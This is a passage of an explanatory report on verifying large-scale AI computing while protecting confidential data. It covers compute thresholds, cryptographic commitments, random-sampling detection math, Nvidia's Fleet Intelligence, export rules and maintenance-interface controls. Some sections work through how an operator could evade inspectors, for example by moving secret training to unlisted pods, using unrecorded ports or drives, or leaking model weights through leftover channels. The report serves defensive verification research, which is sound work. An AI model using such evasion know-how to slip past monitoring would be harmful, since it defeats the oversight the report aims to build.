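# Verifying AI computing without access to raw data: confidentiality, released summaries and disclosure disputes

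## Compute monitoring and what each side needs to protect

In compute monitoring, an outside body observes large-scale AI computing to check that it stays within a rule. "Compute" means computing power. In practice, the monitored sites are data centers, which house thousands of specialized AI chips. A rule might cap the size of a training run, require a license for runs above a certain size, or forbid training at a site that its owner has declared for other work.

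Evidence that such a rule was broken would be on machines that also hold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), customers' conversations and sometimes government work. The operators of these machines cannot hand all this to an inspector. The designs in this field therefore try to let an inspector check everything that matters to the rule without learning the contents of the data. Most of these designs are proposals that nobody has deployed.

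### Why rules attach to chips

The usual argument for monitoring AI computing, which appears in an essay in Lawfare, is mainly that chips are physical objects that someone must make, ship and install. Model weights can be copied in minutes, and ideas spread through conversation. Outsiders can detect chips, governments can give them to some actors and withhold them from others, and anyone with access can count them and meter their use. Very few companies can make the tools for designing advanced chips or the machines for manufacturing them, so a regulator has few companies to deal with. The largest models also need thousands of chips. The essay also warns that control over computing can be used to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

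The simplest thing to check is the size of a training run, which is the number of arithmetic operations it consumed:

$$C = N \times P \times u \times t$$

Here *N* is the number of chips, *P* the peak operations per second of each chip, *u* the fraction of that peak the run achieved, and *t* its length in seconds. Legal thresholds are based on *C*. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reporting above 10²⁶. An inspector can estimate *C* without seeing the model's weights, although *u* gives some indication of how good the operator's engineers are.

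A monitor might also want to know whether a site trains models or only runs them for users, which is called inference. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange updates, so traffic between the machines is heavy. Inference traffic is mostly incoming requests and outgoing answers. Training and inference have become harder to tell apart, though, because reinforcement learning makes a model generate very large amounts of text during training. It is even harder to determine which models a site runs, because the answer is in the weights themselves.

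*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave the most developed early account of how much can be verified with information that isn't secret. It proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state, much as banks keep records and verify identities under anti-money-laundering rules. Providers would secure the infrastructure, keep high-level records of who used how much computing, verify what customers report, and in some cases cut customers off. They already hold much of the data they would need, because they use it for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could likely use that data to tell training from inference and add up the computing a customer consumed. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, it could not tell what data went into training or whether a developer had run a particular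 safety evaluation.

Heim and colleagues qualify that judgment with "likely", and they list evasion of workload classification among the unsolved problems. The approach also has a structural weakness, because some leading AI companies own their data centers or have exclusive partnerships with the firms that do. Heim and colleagues rightly want internal use to fall under the same duties, but a company's records on itself are weak evidence. A rule with serious consequences needs someone outside the company to check compliance, and it will eventually need facts that billing data do not contain.

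### The parties and their evidence

The *operator*, called the prover in technical papers, is the company or state that runs the monitored facility. The *inspectorate*, or verifier, is the body that checks the operator's compliance.

A *raw observation* is unprocessed evidence from the facility, such as captured network traffic, memory contents, camera footage or access logs. *Measurement* means capturing and preserving raw observations, regardless of who may later read them. *Disclosure* means passing information drawn from them to the inspectorate or anyone else outside the operator. Much of the resistance to monitoring comes from confusing measurement with disclosure. For example, a camera that records onto a sealed disk inside the operator's building is measuring, but disclosure happens only if someone passes information from the footage outside the operator.

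A sealed disk is of little use if the operator can quietly rewrite it. The standard remedy is a *commitment*, a short cryptographic fingerprint (a hash) that fixes a record's content without revealing it. With the common hash function SHA-256, changing one letter from lower case to upper case changes the fingerprint beyond recognition:

`SHA-256("hello") = 2cf24dba…` but `SHA-256("Hello") = 185f8db3…`

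The operator hands over the fingerprint today and keeps the record. If the inspectorate later demands the record, someone can recompute the fingerprint inside the building and check that it matches. There is no known way to find a second record with the same fingerprint. If a record is short and guessable ("pod 17: inference"), an inspector could hash every plausible guess until one matched, so the operator should mix a long random number into the record before computing the fingerprint. A commitment shows only that nobody has altered the record since the operator committed to it, and the record could have been false from the start.

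Much of the technical work on verification assumes a *covert adversary*, a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. This assumption makes a verification system far easier to design, because the system only has to make detection likely rather than make cheating impossible. The assumption fits a listed company with customers and a share price fairly well, but is less suited to a government that believes it could gain a decisive advantage before anyone reacted.

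### Whose secrets a data center holds

Several parties own what people often call "the operator's confidential data", so no single party can decide to share all of it.

| Secret | Whose it is | Where it turns up in raw observations |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The operator | Memory; network traffic when machines load a model |
| Code and training data | The operator | Memory, storage drives, internal traffic |
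| Prompts and outputs | Customers | Traffic in and out; memory; logs |
| Security layout: cameras, locks, network maps | The facility | Camera footage, access logs, configuration files |
| Military or intelligence use | A state | Content, but also timing, volume and staff names |

Who needs to protect what depends on the business model. When a cloud company rents bare machines to an AI developer, the weights and code belong to the customer, and the operator may never have seen them. Whether or not it has, an operator that agrees to disclose its own records has no authority to disclose its customers'. Contracts and privacy law restrict what it can share, and secrecy law may too if a ministry rents capacity from it.

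Unlike the other items on the list, military use is not fully protected by encryption. A competitor gains little from the encrypted traffic of a commercial chatbot, but a foreign service that sees a defense ministry's usage triple on a particular night learns something without reading any of the content. Some customers also need to hide the fact that they are customers.

### What the inspectorate has to protect

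The inspectorate's concerns get less attention, perhaps because they sound less like property. Its instruments (taps on network cables, cameras, power meters, seals) stay for months in a building that the operator controls. The operator's staff could route a cable around a tap, feed a camera old footage or copy the key an instrument uses to sign its readings. If such tampering is possible, even a complete and well-preserved record can't prove what the computers did.

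The operator has a reasonable competing demand to take the instrument apart and check for a hidden transmitter, particularly if a rival government supplied it. The two demands can both be met if the instrument's security doesn't depend on a secret design. Both sides can then study the blueprint and the code, and the inspectorate keeps only the signing keys secret.

The inspectorate must also keep secret which records it will check next. Inspectors can rarely examine everything, so they examine a sample, which deters cheating only if the operator cannot predict it. An operator that knows in advance which records the inspectorate will demand needs to keep only those records accurate. The operator must therefore hand over its commitments before the inspectorate makes its random choice. Even a visa application or a hotel booking can reveal the inspectorate's plans.

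### A regulator at home, a rival abroad

A national regulator can license, subpoena and fine companies. Its inspectors are citizens bound by secrecy law, and courts can settle disputes over what it may see. The main danger is that it sees too much. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, raises this concern under the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and its First, which protects speech. She argues that the serious constitutional concerns arise when monitoring requires access to encrypted user data or obliges companies to build the means of decrypting it, and she links these concerns to the long dispute over encryption backdoors.

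Her objection hardly applies to a scheme that relies on chip counts, power draw and computing totals. It applies directly to a scheme that captures all network traffic, even if the captured data stay in the building and inspectors normally see only a verdict. It isn't obvious whether a court would call it a search when the state compels a company to record something that no official reads, so designers who assume that on-site storage settles the privacy question may be wrong.

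Between rival states, the main concern is espionage rather than constitutional law. No court has authority over them, and neither can compel the other. Each must assume that the other's inspectors report to an intelligence service and that leaked model weights would strengthen a military competitor. Arms-control inspectors have worked under such conditions for decades through "managed access", which allows inspections under agreed restrictions such as shrouding equipment. Because inspectors cannot order disclosure as a domestic regulator could, they need a system whose design the inspected state can verify for itself.

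### What existed in early December 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the companies agreed to maintain internal controls on their frontier models, an internal team to test those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, and it sets no qualifications or independence standards for the auditors and no duty to publish their reports. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that when officials met the signatories on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and will aim to have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027. The auditors are to monitor model safety.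 The published commitments do not require them to count chips or reconstruct what a data center computed.

Export control is closer to computing itself. In mid-November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule that it says is meant to stop companies from circumventing chip restrictions by using the chips remotely in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Under the rule, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. TechCrunch equates that figure to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200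 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The agency expects suppliers to keep records of the checks that foreign data centers make on their customers' ownership. According to The National Law Review, if a data center cannot or will not answer a supplier's questions, that is a "red flag" the supplier must resolve before proceeding. The paperwork covers who the customers are and how much capacity they get, but not what they compute.

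Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, added telemetry on November 30. It will require "neoclouds" outside the United States (younger firms whose business is renting out AI chips) to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. The stated purpose is "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (quoted in Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia first announced the software as an opt-in tool for managing fleets of chips, and said early on that it produces read-only data and cannot change how a chip is configured. Later, but before the neocloud requirement, cloud firms in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enroll if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

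The software uses a small program on each server, with public source code, to stream readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Converge Digest says the readings cover the activity of graphics chips (GPUs) and ordinary processors, the links between chips, networking, power and heat. Its list does not include prompts, outputs or model weights. For the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service adds a cryptographic check called attestation. Nvidia's technical description says this check compares a chip against reference records of its proper state. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, sends telemetry without attestation.

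The system also uses communication delay to estimate a chip's location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of a request came from at most 1,000 kilometers away. An operator can add delay to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot make a distant chip seem near unless a closer device replies in its place.

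It is not entirely clear who sees the data. Nvidia hosts the service that gives customers a dashboard of their own fleet, but Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Accounts of the government's role also differ. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that customers use the tool to show US export inspectors what equipment they have and where it is. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia itself does the verifying during those inspections. Both report that the system covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also make physical checks after delivery. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not given a deadline for the requirement or explained how an audit would establish location.

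Fleet Intelligence is the largest working example of remote observation in this area. It does not separate measurement from disclosure, because the software sends readings out of the data center to an American company as it takes them. This may be acceptable for finding smuggled chips, since location and power draw are among the less sensitive information in a data center. Few operators would agree to share network traffic or memory contents this way.

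The United States and China are talking about AI, but so far there have been no inspections. In September, the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its content as a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents and an exchange of best practice in testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither measure involves inspecting data centers. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent added that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but no means of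 verifying this was announced. Trump also used the occasion to oppose global AI rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

US export officials and Nvidia conduct checks abroad on where chips are and who holds them. No publicly announced agreement between states yet appears to let one side examine what the other's data centers compute, though a secret or minor arrangement would be hard to rule out.

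### An invented facility

No such inspection exists, so the example here is invented. Suppose an operator runs a data center of 100 inference pods, each a group of 300 chips that serve models together. The operator has declared that the whole site is used only for inference. Each pod has 5 gigabits per second of monitored traffic. Several companies and one government customer rent capacity. On day 12, a storage drive fails and a technician replaces it.

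A false declaration could hide a large training run. If the operator secretly used all 30,000 chips for training for 30 days, with each chip achieving 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the formula above gives about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU's threshold. The traffic is sensitive because a full recording of one pod's traffic on the day it loads a new model over a 5-gigabit-per-second link could contain the entire model. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each fills one terabyte, which passes through that link in about 27 minutes.

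If one pod trains in secret for those 30 days while the inspectorate examines five randomly chosen pods a day and always recognizes training when it looks, the pod escapes detection with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. A covert adversary would probably not accept a 79% chance of being caught. But if the operator learns each day's list the evening before, it can move the job to an unlisted pod and escape every time, even though the instruments and the number of checks are the same.

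The government customer occupies some of those pods and does not want the inspectorate to know which. The failed drive came from one of the pods and might hold a customer's prompts or weights that the operator never declared. The operator would normally shred it that afternoon.

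## What a complete observation is

An observation is complete only in relation to a claim. A recording of every packet on a facility's network cables is complete for the claim that a certain file never crossed those cables, but it cannot show whether someone carried the file out on a drive. A treaty or license that demands only "full monitoring" therefore doesn't settle what the inspectorate must observe, because that depends on which claim it is checking.

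### What different claims require

A chip count can sometimes settle the claim that one declared training run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. If the run had 1,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip peaks at 10¹⁵ operations per second, it cannot have used more than 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The inspectorate can check this without seeing any traffic or code, but it needs to know which weights the run started from, because an operator could do most of the training elsewhere and bring in the unfinished model.

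Verifying that no undeclared run took place is much harder, because it requires knowing what all the other chips were doing. Even a perfect record of the declared run doesn't show that.

| Claim | What the inspectorate needs a full account of |
|---|---|
| Run A used fewer than 10²⁵ operations | Run A's chips and hours, and the weights it started from |
| Run A used no data from a forbidden collection | Everything that entered Run A's machines, and the weights it started from |
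| No undeclared run took place at this site | The time of every chip on the site, and every route in and out |
| The operator made no undeclared run anywhere | The same for every site, plus evidence that no hidden site exists |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, sorts such claims into four subgoals. The first two are to check that the operator did the computing it declared and that this computing obeys the rule. The other two are to check for undeclared computing on machines the inspectorate knows about and at sites it doesn't know about. If all four checks succeed, compliance follows logically. A state that wants to verify something narrower, such as a positive claim about how one cluster was used, can skip some of them.

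An operator that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of the four checks. If inspectors would catch a false declaration with 95% probability but a hidden site with only 20%, they will catch a careful cheater about 20% of the time, and money spent raising the 95% is wasted. Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which an operator commits a small violation under each heading, none large enough to notice, and together they add up to a significant one. They suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the one in the rule.

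### Proving that nothing else ran

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, describes an asymmetry between positive and negative claims. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it. The report gives the example of nuclear weapons, where the established way to prove possession is to detonate one. No demonstration can prove that a state lacks a capability, so an inspector has to check the places where it could be and rule them out.

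Inspectors make this manageable partly by requiring declarations, which give them a limited list of concrete statements to test, and partly by searching separately for omissions. The finite supply of computing also helps. A chip used all day to answer customers' questions cannot also be used to train a secret model that day, so the more chip time inspectors can match to permitted work, the less is left for anything else.

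The invented facility in the previous section has 30,000 chips, or 900,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. Suppose the inspectorate can match 90% of those chip-days to declared work. At the same 40% of peak as before, the remaining 90,000 would allow a run of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but an operator that used the unmatched time for four months in a row would exceed it. Accounting for chip time therefore limits the size of a secret run, but the limit rises with every month that some chip time remains unmatched.

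This account is reliable only if the operator declares its work truthfully. An operator could label a month of secret training "inference", and the chip-days would still add up. To rule this out, the inspectorate needs a closed boundary around a set of machines, meaning that information can enter or leave only by routes the inspectorate records. It can then check whether the inputs and the declared computation explain everything that came out.

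Cankaya (2026) makes this a premise of his design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He holds that, in principle, someone should be able to recompute all or almost all the traffic that leaves a group of monitored machines. If customers' prompts went in, and rerunning the declared model on those prompts produces exactly the answers that came out, then those answers cannot contain the output of a secret job.

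Much of the traffic at a real data center does not fit this description, including administrators' remote logins, file loading, and constant messages from scheduling software. Cankaya lists as open questions how much of this traffic anyone could recompute and what engineering compromises that would require.

The architecture in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* allows some information in the outputs to go unexplained and measures how much. The operator must show that a permitted computation, run on the recorded inputs, would have predicted a randomly chosen output well. In information theory, an outcome predicted with probability *q* carries −log₂ *q* bits of surprise. A word that the permitted computation predicted with 99% probability carries about 0.015 bits, so a cheater can hide almost nothing in it. If two words were equally likely, the choice between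 them carries a full bit, which a secret job could use to signal a 1 or a 0.

The acceptable size of the remainder depends on what a cheater wants to get out. If 1% of the traffic on one pod's 5-gigabit link stays unexplained, a cheater could use that gap to send out the one-terabyte model from the earlier example in under two days. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically limit hidden physical channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations on a power line, to below a few kilobits per second, though not to zero. At one kilobit per second, sending the same model would take about 250 years, but sending a page of plain text would take only about 24 seconds. A boundary tight enough to stop the theft of a secretly trained model may therefore still let out the answers of a secretly used one.

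Explaining the output also does not rule out a result that stays inside. An operator could secretly train a model and leave it on a disk until the inspectors leave. The inspectorate therefore needs both the account of chip time and the account of information. Cankaya adds an optional test for hidden contents, in which an external device fills the machine's memory with random data and then requests pieces of it at short notice. A machine that is storing something else in that space cannot return them in time.

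### Computing outside the boundary

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a method for committing to all the information that enters and leaves a data center, which would give inspectors raw evidence for checking declared work. Another version of the paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), excludes undeclared computing resources entirely. That limit is reasonable, but inspectors can't learn anything about a second building from even a perfect record of the first one's traffic.

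Instruments at declared sites can't close this gap, so the inspectorate needs other evidence, such as where chips went after they left the factory. Harack and colleagues point out that tracking chips this way can mislead if a state also makes chips in secret. They expect satellite images and intelligence operations to limit how much a state can leave out of its declarations.

Baker and colleagues outline six redundant "layers" to deal with gaps. Each layer is a set of similar methods that is meant to cover all four subgoals on its own. The first uses security features inside AI chips to log what the chips do. The second uses network taps to intercept the data that chips exchange, and the third uses analog sensors, such as power meters, to check that declared work accounts for what the chips did. The other three rely on people, through programs that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews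 with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

Two independent layers that would each find a hidden site half the time would together find it three times out of four. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which seems optimistic for whistleblowing and interviews, since one small and loyal team could defeat both. They admit that it is unclear how well the people-based layers would work, and that this depends on how many accomplices a violation needs. They also think it will probably be possible to circumvent the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Their evidence is a literature review, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews, and nobody has tried all six layers together.

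### What random checks can find

For the records made inside a closed boundary, Cankaya's slogan is to capture everything and then audit random samples. If a fraction *p* of the records break the rule, one randomly chosen record is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one violation is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

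To have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, the inspectorate needs about 3/*p* checks, where *p* is the violation rate. That is about 300 checks for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

The formula does not include the number of records, so inspectors need to check only a tiny share of them at a large site. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If inspectors checked about 11,000 requests, or one in about 1.6 million, and found no failures, they could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rule.

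Sampling also works better when the records are small. Suppose one of the invented facility's 100 pods trains in secret for a whole month. If inspectors pick one pod at random and examine its entire month, they check 720 pod-hours and have a 1% chance of finding the training. If they instead check 300 pod-hours chosen at random from the whole facility, they do less than half the work and have a 95% chance of finding it. The units sampled should reflect computing time, though. If inspectors sampled from a list of jobs in which a month of training and a single chatbot reply were each one line, they would almost never draw the training run.

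The formula assumes that an inspector who looks at a violation always recognizes it. If inspectors recognize only half of the violations they look at, the effective rate drops from 1% to 0.5%, and 300 checks have about a 78% chance of catching one. False alarms are also possible. If an honest operator's sound record fails one check in a thousand because of a hardware fault or a software bug, the same arithmetic gives a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 3,000 checks. Cankaya worries about false alarms because a cheater has less to fear if he knows that inspectors dismiss anomalies as malfunctions. He wants the parties to learn the typical false alarms through testing before they rely on the system.

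A more basic limit is that *p* is the violation rate among the records that exist. A violation through an unrecorded route, such as a maintenance port or a drive carried out by a technician, adds nothing to *p*. If every violation goes unrecorded, *p* is zero, and the formula gives 1 − 1ⁿ = 0 for every *n*. A million clean checks would then be consistent with cheating on any scale. Worse, they would look reassuring, because the inspectorate could truthfully report finding no violation in a million random records.

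Negotiators should therefore settle coverage before they discuss sampling rates. An operator that can keep one useful route off the list can agree to many checks, because none of them will examine that route. Negotiators may want to start with the sampling rate because it is a single number they can compromise on, while coverage is a long list of cables, ports and doors.

### Totals or individual workloads

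Even with every route covered, the parties have to decide how much detail a record should hold. Cankaya expects that totals, such as the number of operations in a training run or the split between training and inference, are "not sufficient" against covert development or use. He has in mind rules that go well beyond a cap on size. For example, states might agree to run only models that have passed certain tests, to keep models' reasoning readable to humans, or to ban uses such as large-scale fraud. The number of operations would not reveal such fraud, because an approved model performs about as many when it writes fraudulent letters as when it writes cover letters.

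Cankaya concludes that the evidence must identify every forward pass, which is a single passage of data through a model, and tie it to the hardware it ran on and the time it ran. With such a record, inspectors could in principle check for violations of any rule, including rules not yet written. Cankaya is not fully certain of this, and he asks his readers whether it attempts too much.

Coarser evidence may take less effort to collect and require less intrusion. Baker and colleagues limit their whole scheme to computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over several months. They argue that checking anything finer could require more precise methods and intrusive inspections of weaker clusters and even consumer hardware. They suggest that leaving small-scale computing unchecked could be a benefit because it limits government overreach, but they concede that a frontier model might be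 dangerous even in small-scale use. They don't claim that totals are enough for every rule, and for rules about models, data and code, they would have operators declare all three through technology that keeps the contents confidential.

Harack and colleagues treat the level of certainty as a choice for states, which must spend money, give up some security, or accept delays or slower computing to get more of it. On this view, a government that only wants warning of very large training runs has little reason to seek a record of every chatbot reply.

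How detailed the evidence must be to verify a cap on training depends on the size of the site. Coarse evidence is enough where the hardware could not reach the cap, as with the 1,000 chips above. But the invented facility's 30,000 chips could pass 10²⁵ operations in about ten days, and a total above the cap would not show whether the operations went to one forbidden run or to millions of small permitted jobs. So at a large site, even the simplest rule requires the inspectorate to assign chip time to particular workloads. It might do this by pod and by hour rather than for every forward pass, provided that it can still tell training from inference.

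Cankaya's standard therefore seems right for rules about which models an operator runs and what people use them for, but excessive for a cap alone. However, he also argues that inspectors can re-evaluate old records with newer software. They can always reduce a detailed record to a total, but they cannot recover detail that nobody captured. This is a reason to capture more than today's rule needs. But companies would then have to record their customers' conversations in case a future rule makes them relevant, which strengthens Lu's constitutional objection.

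The threshold is also hard to set. Harack and colleagues plan for a world in which developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. If that happens, a rule that exempts small sites would exempt the ones a cheater would use. Baker and colleagues partly avoid this by counting all the chips that one organization controls, wherever they are, but the inspectorate then has to know who controls a great many small sites.

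### Whether more assurance exposes more secrets

Fine-grained evidence faces an old objection from arms control. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who describe monitoring as a trade-off. One side needs transparency to be sure the other is complying, but the same transparency may reveal weaknesses that the first side could exploit in an arms race or a war. Harack and colleagues give historical examples. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspections revealed about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention still lacks a formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to collect information about civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets.

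Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, that AI turns the trade-off into a loop. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see. This leaves doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter verification. That means more intrusive access, which revives the fear of espionage. Better analysis software speeds up the loop, because software that can spot a forbidden training run in a stream of data can also infer other things from the same data. Daley concludes that technically stronger monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach.

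The objection is weaker when measurement is separate from disclosure. Suppose the invented facility has a maintenance port that nobody records, and the operator agrees to install a recorder that writes to a sealed disk in the building. If 1% of the sessions on that port break the rule, a confidential on-site check of 300 random sessions raises the chance of finding a violation there from zero to 95%. The inspectorate still receives a single pass or fail for the whole facility, which is at most one bit of information, so the operator allows much more measurement without giving up additional secrets.

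Harack and colleagues argue that a mechanism which demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might face no trade-off between assurance and confidentiality. They add that the trade-off also disappears when a rival's intelligence agencies already know whatever an inspection would reveal. Daley does not really disagree, since he says only that more assurance *may* expose valuable information. He proposes what he calls filterability, meaning that a monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party verify what the system collected, kept and passed on. He calls it a conjecture that anyone could achieve this for AI computing against a hostile state. That caution is reasonable, because nobody has built such a system at full scale.

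Even if the system works perfectly, part of the objection still holds, because better coverage here means more disclosure. To know that a boundary is closed, the inspectorate must learn where it runs. It has to see how many machines there are, how cables connect them and which doors lead to them, and a pass or fail result from a sealed computer cannot replace this. A rival could use this information to estimate how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are, two of the things Daley expects a state to protect.

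The same problem is more severe in the search for hidden sites, because the most useful evidence is the location of every chip, which armed forces will not want to reveal. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors could monitor hardware strictly while its exact location stays hidden, for example by keeping it in containers that the operator can move. They present this as a subject for further research.

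Sealed recordings of everything that crossed a facility's boundary would be worth stealing even if no official ever read them, and they become more valuable with every route the inspectorate adds. Daley warns that a long series of narrow verdicts could also reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival can keep the verdicts until it has better tools for interpreting them.

However good the coverage, some doubt will remain. "We will not prove the negative," Daley writes, citing the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued about on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a measurement, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Negotiators of a limit on AI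 computing would face a similar choice. They would have to decide how small a violation, *p*, the checks must be able to find, and could then use the formula to calculate how many checks that takes.

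## Maintenance interfaces, removable storage and people

The detection formula covers only records that exist, and most designs for monitoring AI computing take their records from the main network links. When Cankaya follows a single chatbot request through his system, he leaves out the secure setup of the site and assumes that the operator can communicate with a monitored pod only through a link that inspectors have tapped. Other controls have to make that assumption true, because in a working data center administrators reach the servers through separate maintenance connections, technicians carry drives in and out, and electricians and cleaners walk past the racks.

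Repairs are also too common to treat as exceptions. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes sites so dense with equipment that hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. Suppose the invented facility's 30,000 chips are in 7,500 servers, each with four chips and eight storage drives. If 1% of the 60,000 drives fail each year, technicians replace 600 a year, or one or two a day.

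Restricting one route into a site tends to move work to another. If a site forbids remote support, the vendor's engineer has to visit in person. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls for data centers that must withstand the best-equipped state attackers ("SL5" means Security Level 5). The controls would disconnect the network that handles model weights from all outside networks and cap how fast data can leave its innermost parts. Any larger transfer would have to travel on encrypted physical media. That is sensible protection against theft, but an inspectorate that had planned to tap a cable would have to keep track of a drive carried by hand.

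### Maintenance interfaces

Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller, with its own processor, memory and software, and often its own network socket. It runs whenever the server has power, even if the server is off. Administrators can use it from another building to switch the server on, see its screen, read its temperature, or install an operating system if the server no longer starts. Without these controllers, someone would have to walk to the rack each time, which is impractical with 7,500 servers.

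The controllers usually sit on a separate management network, so a tap on a pod's main link doesn't record the traffic that passes through them. It also misses traffic through several other interfaces that engineers need.

| Interface | What it is for | Record that makes it observable | Secrets in that record | How to limit exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Starting, repairing and reinstalling servers remotely | All commands, screens and files in each session | Passwords, network layout, file contents | The record stays on site; the inspectorate gets a fingerprint |
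| Firmware update | Replacing the built-in software that starts and runs a component | Fingerprints of the firmware before and after | Version numbers, which could point a rival to unrepaired flaws | A computer on site compares them with an approved list and releases "match" or "no match" |
| Diagnostic port | Testing a component directly through a cable | Seal on the port, footage, a copy of the readings | Memory contents, the chip maker's trade secrets | The test tool and its readings never leave the site |
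| Vendor remote support | Letting the manufacturer's engineers investigate a fault | The session, its approval and every file sent out | Customer data in crash reports | The operator removes customer data first; the inspectorate sees only the approval and the file size |

NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the main US catalog of security controls, already covers much of this in its family of maintenance controls. Under revision 5, an organization approves and monitors remote maintenance, requires strong proof of identity, keeps records, and closes both the session and the network connection when the work is finished. It also controls the tools technicians bring, keeps a list of authorized maintenance staff, and assigns a qualified person to supervise anyone who lacks the required authorization.

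These controls protect an organization from outsiders and from its own careless or disloyal employees. But the organization keeps the records and could rewrite them. An inspectorate that suspects the organization would need four additions or changes to these controls.

Verification would start with an inventory of every controller, port and support line, including unused ones, because recording equipment cannot cover a port that is missing from the list. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare a nuclear facility's declared design with the building, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. In a data center, inspectors could open randomly chosen servers and compare them with the declared design. The operator would disable or seal unused ports, and inspectors would check the seals.

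All maintenance connections would then pass through a monitored gateway. An administrator logs in to the gateway, which relays commands to the controller and records them. If a vendor's engineer has an encrypted connection that runs all the way to the server, an inspector cannot read even a complete recording unless someone has preserved the key. The gateway should therefore decrypt and re-encrypt the session, or store the session keys with the sealed record.

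Each approval would name one fault and one machine, and the connection would close automatically after a set time, say two hours. This would leave an inspector less to explain, because each session would belong to a repair that should have left other traces, such as an error message or a used spare part. Emergencies need an exception. NIST warns that requiring two people's approval can be risky when an immediate response protects public safety or the environment. An operator facing a cooling failure could open a session first and get approval afterwards, provided that the gateway records emergency sessions like any others. Frequent emergency sessions at one site would give the inspectorate reason to ask questions.

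Finally, the gateway would commit to the record as it makes it. It could cut the recording into one-minute pieces and calculate a chain of fingerprints:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i \,\|\, m_i)$$

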